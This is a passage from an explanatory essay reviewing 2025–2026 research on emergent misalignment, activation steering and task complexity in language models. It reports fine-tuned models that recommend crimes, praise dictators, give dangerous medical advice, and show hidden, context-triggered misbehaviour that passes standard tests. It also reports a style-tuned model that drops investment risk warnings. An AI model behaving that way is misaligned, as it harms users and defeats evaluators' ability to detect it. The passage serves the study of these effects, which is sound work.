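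Critics have objected that terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" are too vague to test the hypothesis. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, therefore restate it in terms of program length. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score. The information a model contains about the task is then

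complexity without the model − complexity with access to the model's weights

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. If the shortest program needs 10 billion bits without a model and 1 million with it, the model contains 9.999 billion bits of information about the task. Nobody can calculate the length of the shortest possible program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs that work, which give an upper limit on that length.

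In one study, programs as small as 151 kilobytes, about the size of a photograph, could adapt models with 3 to 32 billion weights to perform well on some tasks. But getting the best performance from models trained only to predict text often took programs of megabytes or gigabytes. After post-training (the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant), much shorter programs were enough. So post-training made these abilities much easier to use, even if the earlier training had made them possible.

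A short program can still teach a model something new, such as the door code. An update of 151 kilobytes could hold roughly 90,000 four-digit codes, so an update's small size is weak evidence that it changed only the model's goals.

### Steering a model without retraining it

To find a direction for activation steering, engineers typically record the model's activations for answers that show a trait and for answers that don't, then subtract one average from the other. This gives a vector v, which they add to the activations h as the model writes:

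h′ = h + α × v

Here α sets the strength of the push.

Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, tested activation steering on two 8-billion-weight models, Llama and Aya, using yes-or-no questions about six traits. When they chose which three layers to steer separately for each question, the average probability of the answer matching a trait called "cognitive enhancement" rose from 74.2% to 92.7% in Llama, but only from 88.1% to 88.5% in Aya. When they steered the same three layers for every question, Aya became less likely to give the matching answer for three of the six traits.

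Strong steering can also make a model's writing less fluent. Nelwan and Wicaksono measured this but did not test other skills, such as mathematics. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's experiments, steering a model towards a user's values lowered the ratings of its logic. If goals and abilities were fully separate, this steering should not have made the model's arguments worse.

### From insecure code to bad advice

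The best-known evidence that the effects of tuning can spread beyond its target is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour in unrelated situations. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with security flaws without disclosing them. The tuned model then sometimes recommended crimes, praised dictators or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that weren't about code.

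*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that, in the original results, 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of answers to a broader set of 48. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and on the same tests, neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security course. This suggests that the model learned from the apparent intention behind the code as well as from the code itself.

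In OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), training GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law or car maintenance also made it broadly misaligned. Rewarding a reasoning model for bad answers during reinforcement learning had the same effect. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the effect in models with only half a billion weights, and from a single rank-1 adapter, the simplest kind of trained add-on. Finding a low-rank change therefore doesn't mean that it affects only one thing.

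### Why does the change spread?

One explanation is that the model learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and the narrow training strengthens a bad one. Wang and colleagues used a second network to break GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features. Strengthening one of these, a "toxic persona" feature, made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They limited how much they changed the feature so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and they traced the features to web text about villains and domination.

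Nadaf looked for such characters in a model with 14 billion weights before any harmful tuning. The model read the same answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful, so differences in its activity had to come from the description. When Nadaf removed the directions corresponding to these differences throughout training on bad advice, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. However, the model also failed to learn the bad advice, so the experiment didn't show how to teach a narrow behaviour while preventing the broad one.

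*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers another explanation, arguing that narrow tuning weakens the model's earlier alignment. But Wang and colleagues also tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so loss of safety training can't be the whole cause. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a third explanation, in which general misalignment is a more stable solution than bad behaviour limited to one subject and fits the training data better.

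Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that misalignment caused by tuning spreads mainly to prompts that resemble the training data. Before tuning, they measured how close each test prompt's activations were to the average for the training prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the farther a prompt was from that average, the less harmful the tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73. With the same content, training examples written as advice caused much more misalignment than examples written as code.

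They also found that different datasets can change a model in different directions. In one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical direction from the model trained on bad medical advice lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised the rate to 15.28%.

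Li and colleagues conclude that these models have not simply adopted a general evil character. Character may still play a role, since the features that Wang and colleagues found do control behaviour. But a "misalignment direction" found with one dataset may not work for another.

### Hidden changes and quick repairs

Under the quick-tuning definition of capability, a model still has a behaviour if a little training brings it back. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code, which suggests that the model still had its helpful behaviour. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives reason for caution about such repairs. Its models also seemed to recover almost at once, but most of the effect came from a difference in the length of the training answers.

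A model retrained to behave well may still misbehave in some situations. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good assistant answers. The models could pass the usual tests but give misaligned answers when the prompt resembled a coding task.

The same pattern appeared when the training data mixed good and bad examples. A version of GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% good answers almost never gave misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When asked to write its answers as Python code, it gave misaligned ones 22.3% of the time.

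In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were poisonous fish dishes. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Its TruthfulQA score didn't change. An apparently single goal can therefore be a set of tendencies that depend on the situation, and an engineer who tests only some situations may wrongly conclude that a value has changed everywhere.

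### Did the misaligned models lose ability?

In November 2026, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), measured misalignment and capability separately. They tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets that can cause emergent misalignment, and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data. If r is the rate of a behaviour before tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards, their measure of the change is

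(r′ − r) ÷ (1 − r)

A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, counts as 0.5, because it covers half the distance to 100%. The capability measure is the average change in scores on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions. The table shows results for six of the models, averaged over the 13 datasets.

| Model | Rise in bad behaviour | Change in capability (points) | Change in coherent answers (points) |
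|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Six of the eight models stayed within 1.7 points of their original capability. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-8B behaved much worse but scored about as well on the capability tests as before. Emergent misalignment is therefore better evidence that a model's inclinations are linked to one another than that they are linked to its abilities.

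But the separation is incomplete. Qwen3-8B gave far fewer coherent answers, and Domingues and colleagues measured bad behaviour only in coherent answers. Ministral became less capable and behaved worse, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes.

The effect also depended heavily on the model and the training in this experiment. Models trained on insecure code had a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions, although they showed more discrimination on the broader tests. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed with any dataset. Domingues and colleagues suggest that its design may have protected it, because their adapters changed attention (which combines information from different tokens) in only 16 of its 64 layers.

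### Shorter answers in Korean

The same Qwen model did change when Han (2026) tuned its writing style and attached adapters to more of the network. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han trained it on 519 examples of short, plain Korean answers. The share of its answers with bullet points fell from 97.3% to 0.6%, and their median length fell from at least 1,329 characters to 152. Han then looked for changes in two behaviours that the training had not targeted.

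In one test, the model answered questions about people when the text didn't contain the answer, so the correct response was "unknown". Before tuning, the model named someone 18.59% of the time. Three training runs on the short answers raised this by an average of 0.82 percentage points, while three runs on the original long answers to the same prompts lowered it by 1.53 points. The two kinds of training had clearly different effects, but only one of the three short-answer runs differed clearly from the untuned model.

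The model also gave more answers that matched social stereotypes. If A is how often it names someone and L is the share of those answers that are stereotyped, then stereotyped answers make up A × L of all its responses. Han divides the change in this share into two parts:

change in A × L = (old L × change in A) + (new A × change in L)

In the first run, stereotyped answers rose by 1.24 percentage points. Of that rise, 1.15 points came from the tuned model answering more often, and only 0.09 came from a change in which answers it chose. The tuned model was answering a different set of questions, though, so its underlying bias may still have changed.

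The other behaviour was warning users about investment risks, such as losing their money. By a strict count, the model gave 27.6% of the required warnings before tuning and 6.1% afterwards. When Han then asked both versions for answers of 400 or 800 characters, the tuned model gave 3 to 5 percentage points fewer of the required warnings. There was no clear difference at 100 or 200 characters.

Most of the drop therefore also appeared in the untuned model when it had to be brief, which suggests that the tuned model could still give the warnings. Han could not confirm afterwards which version had produced each original set of answers. When the text contained the answer to a question about people, accuracy was 88.2% before the style tuning and 89.8% after. The missing warning still matters to a user who asks about an investment, whether or not the model could have given it.

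### Goal, style or character?

A vector that changes a model's behaviour does not necessarily encode a goal. Suppose an engineer finds one that makes a travel assistant favour cheap flights. If it encodes the goal of saving money, the assistant should also look for discount codes and suggest a train when that costs less. If it encodes a style, the assistant might talk about bargains but book the same flights as before. If it encodes a miserly character, the assistant might also advise the user not to tip.

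Engineers would need tests like these to know what they had changed. Yes-or-no questions about traits can't distinguish the three cases. Nadaf's comparison is more informative. About 82% of the directions shared by reckless speakers on different subjects lay outside those for writing style, so style alone is an unlikely explanation. But recklessness is a character trait, and the experiment did not test whether the model would pursue a fixed outcome when circumstances changed.

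Larger models might also be organized differently. Ngo and colleagues expect planning towards internal goals to become more common as AI advances, because planning makes good use of limited data. This might give engineers a clearer goal to find and change, but a network could also plan without storing its goal in one place. Domingues and colleagues found no clear link between a model's size and how easily it became misaligned. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest of their eight models, changed more than any other except Ministral-3-14B, while Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B changed by almost the same amount.
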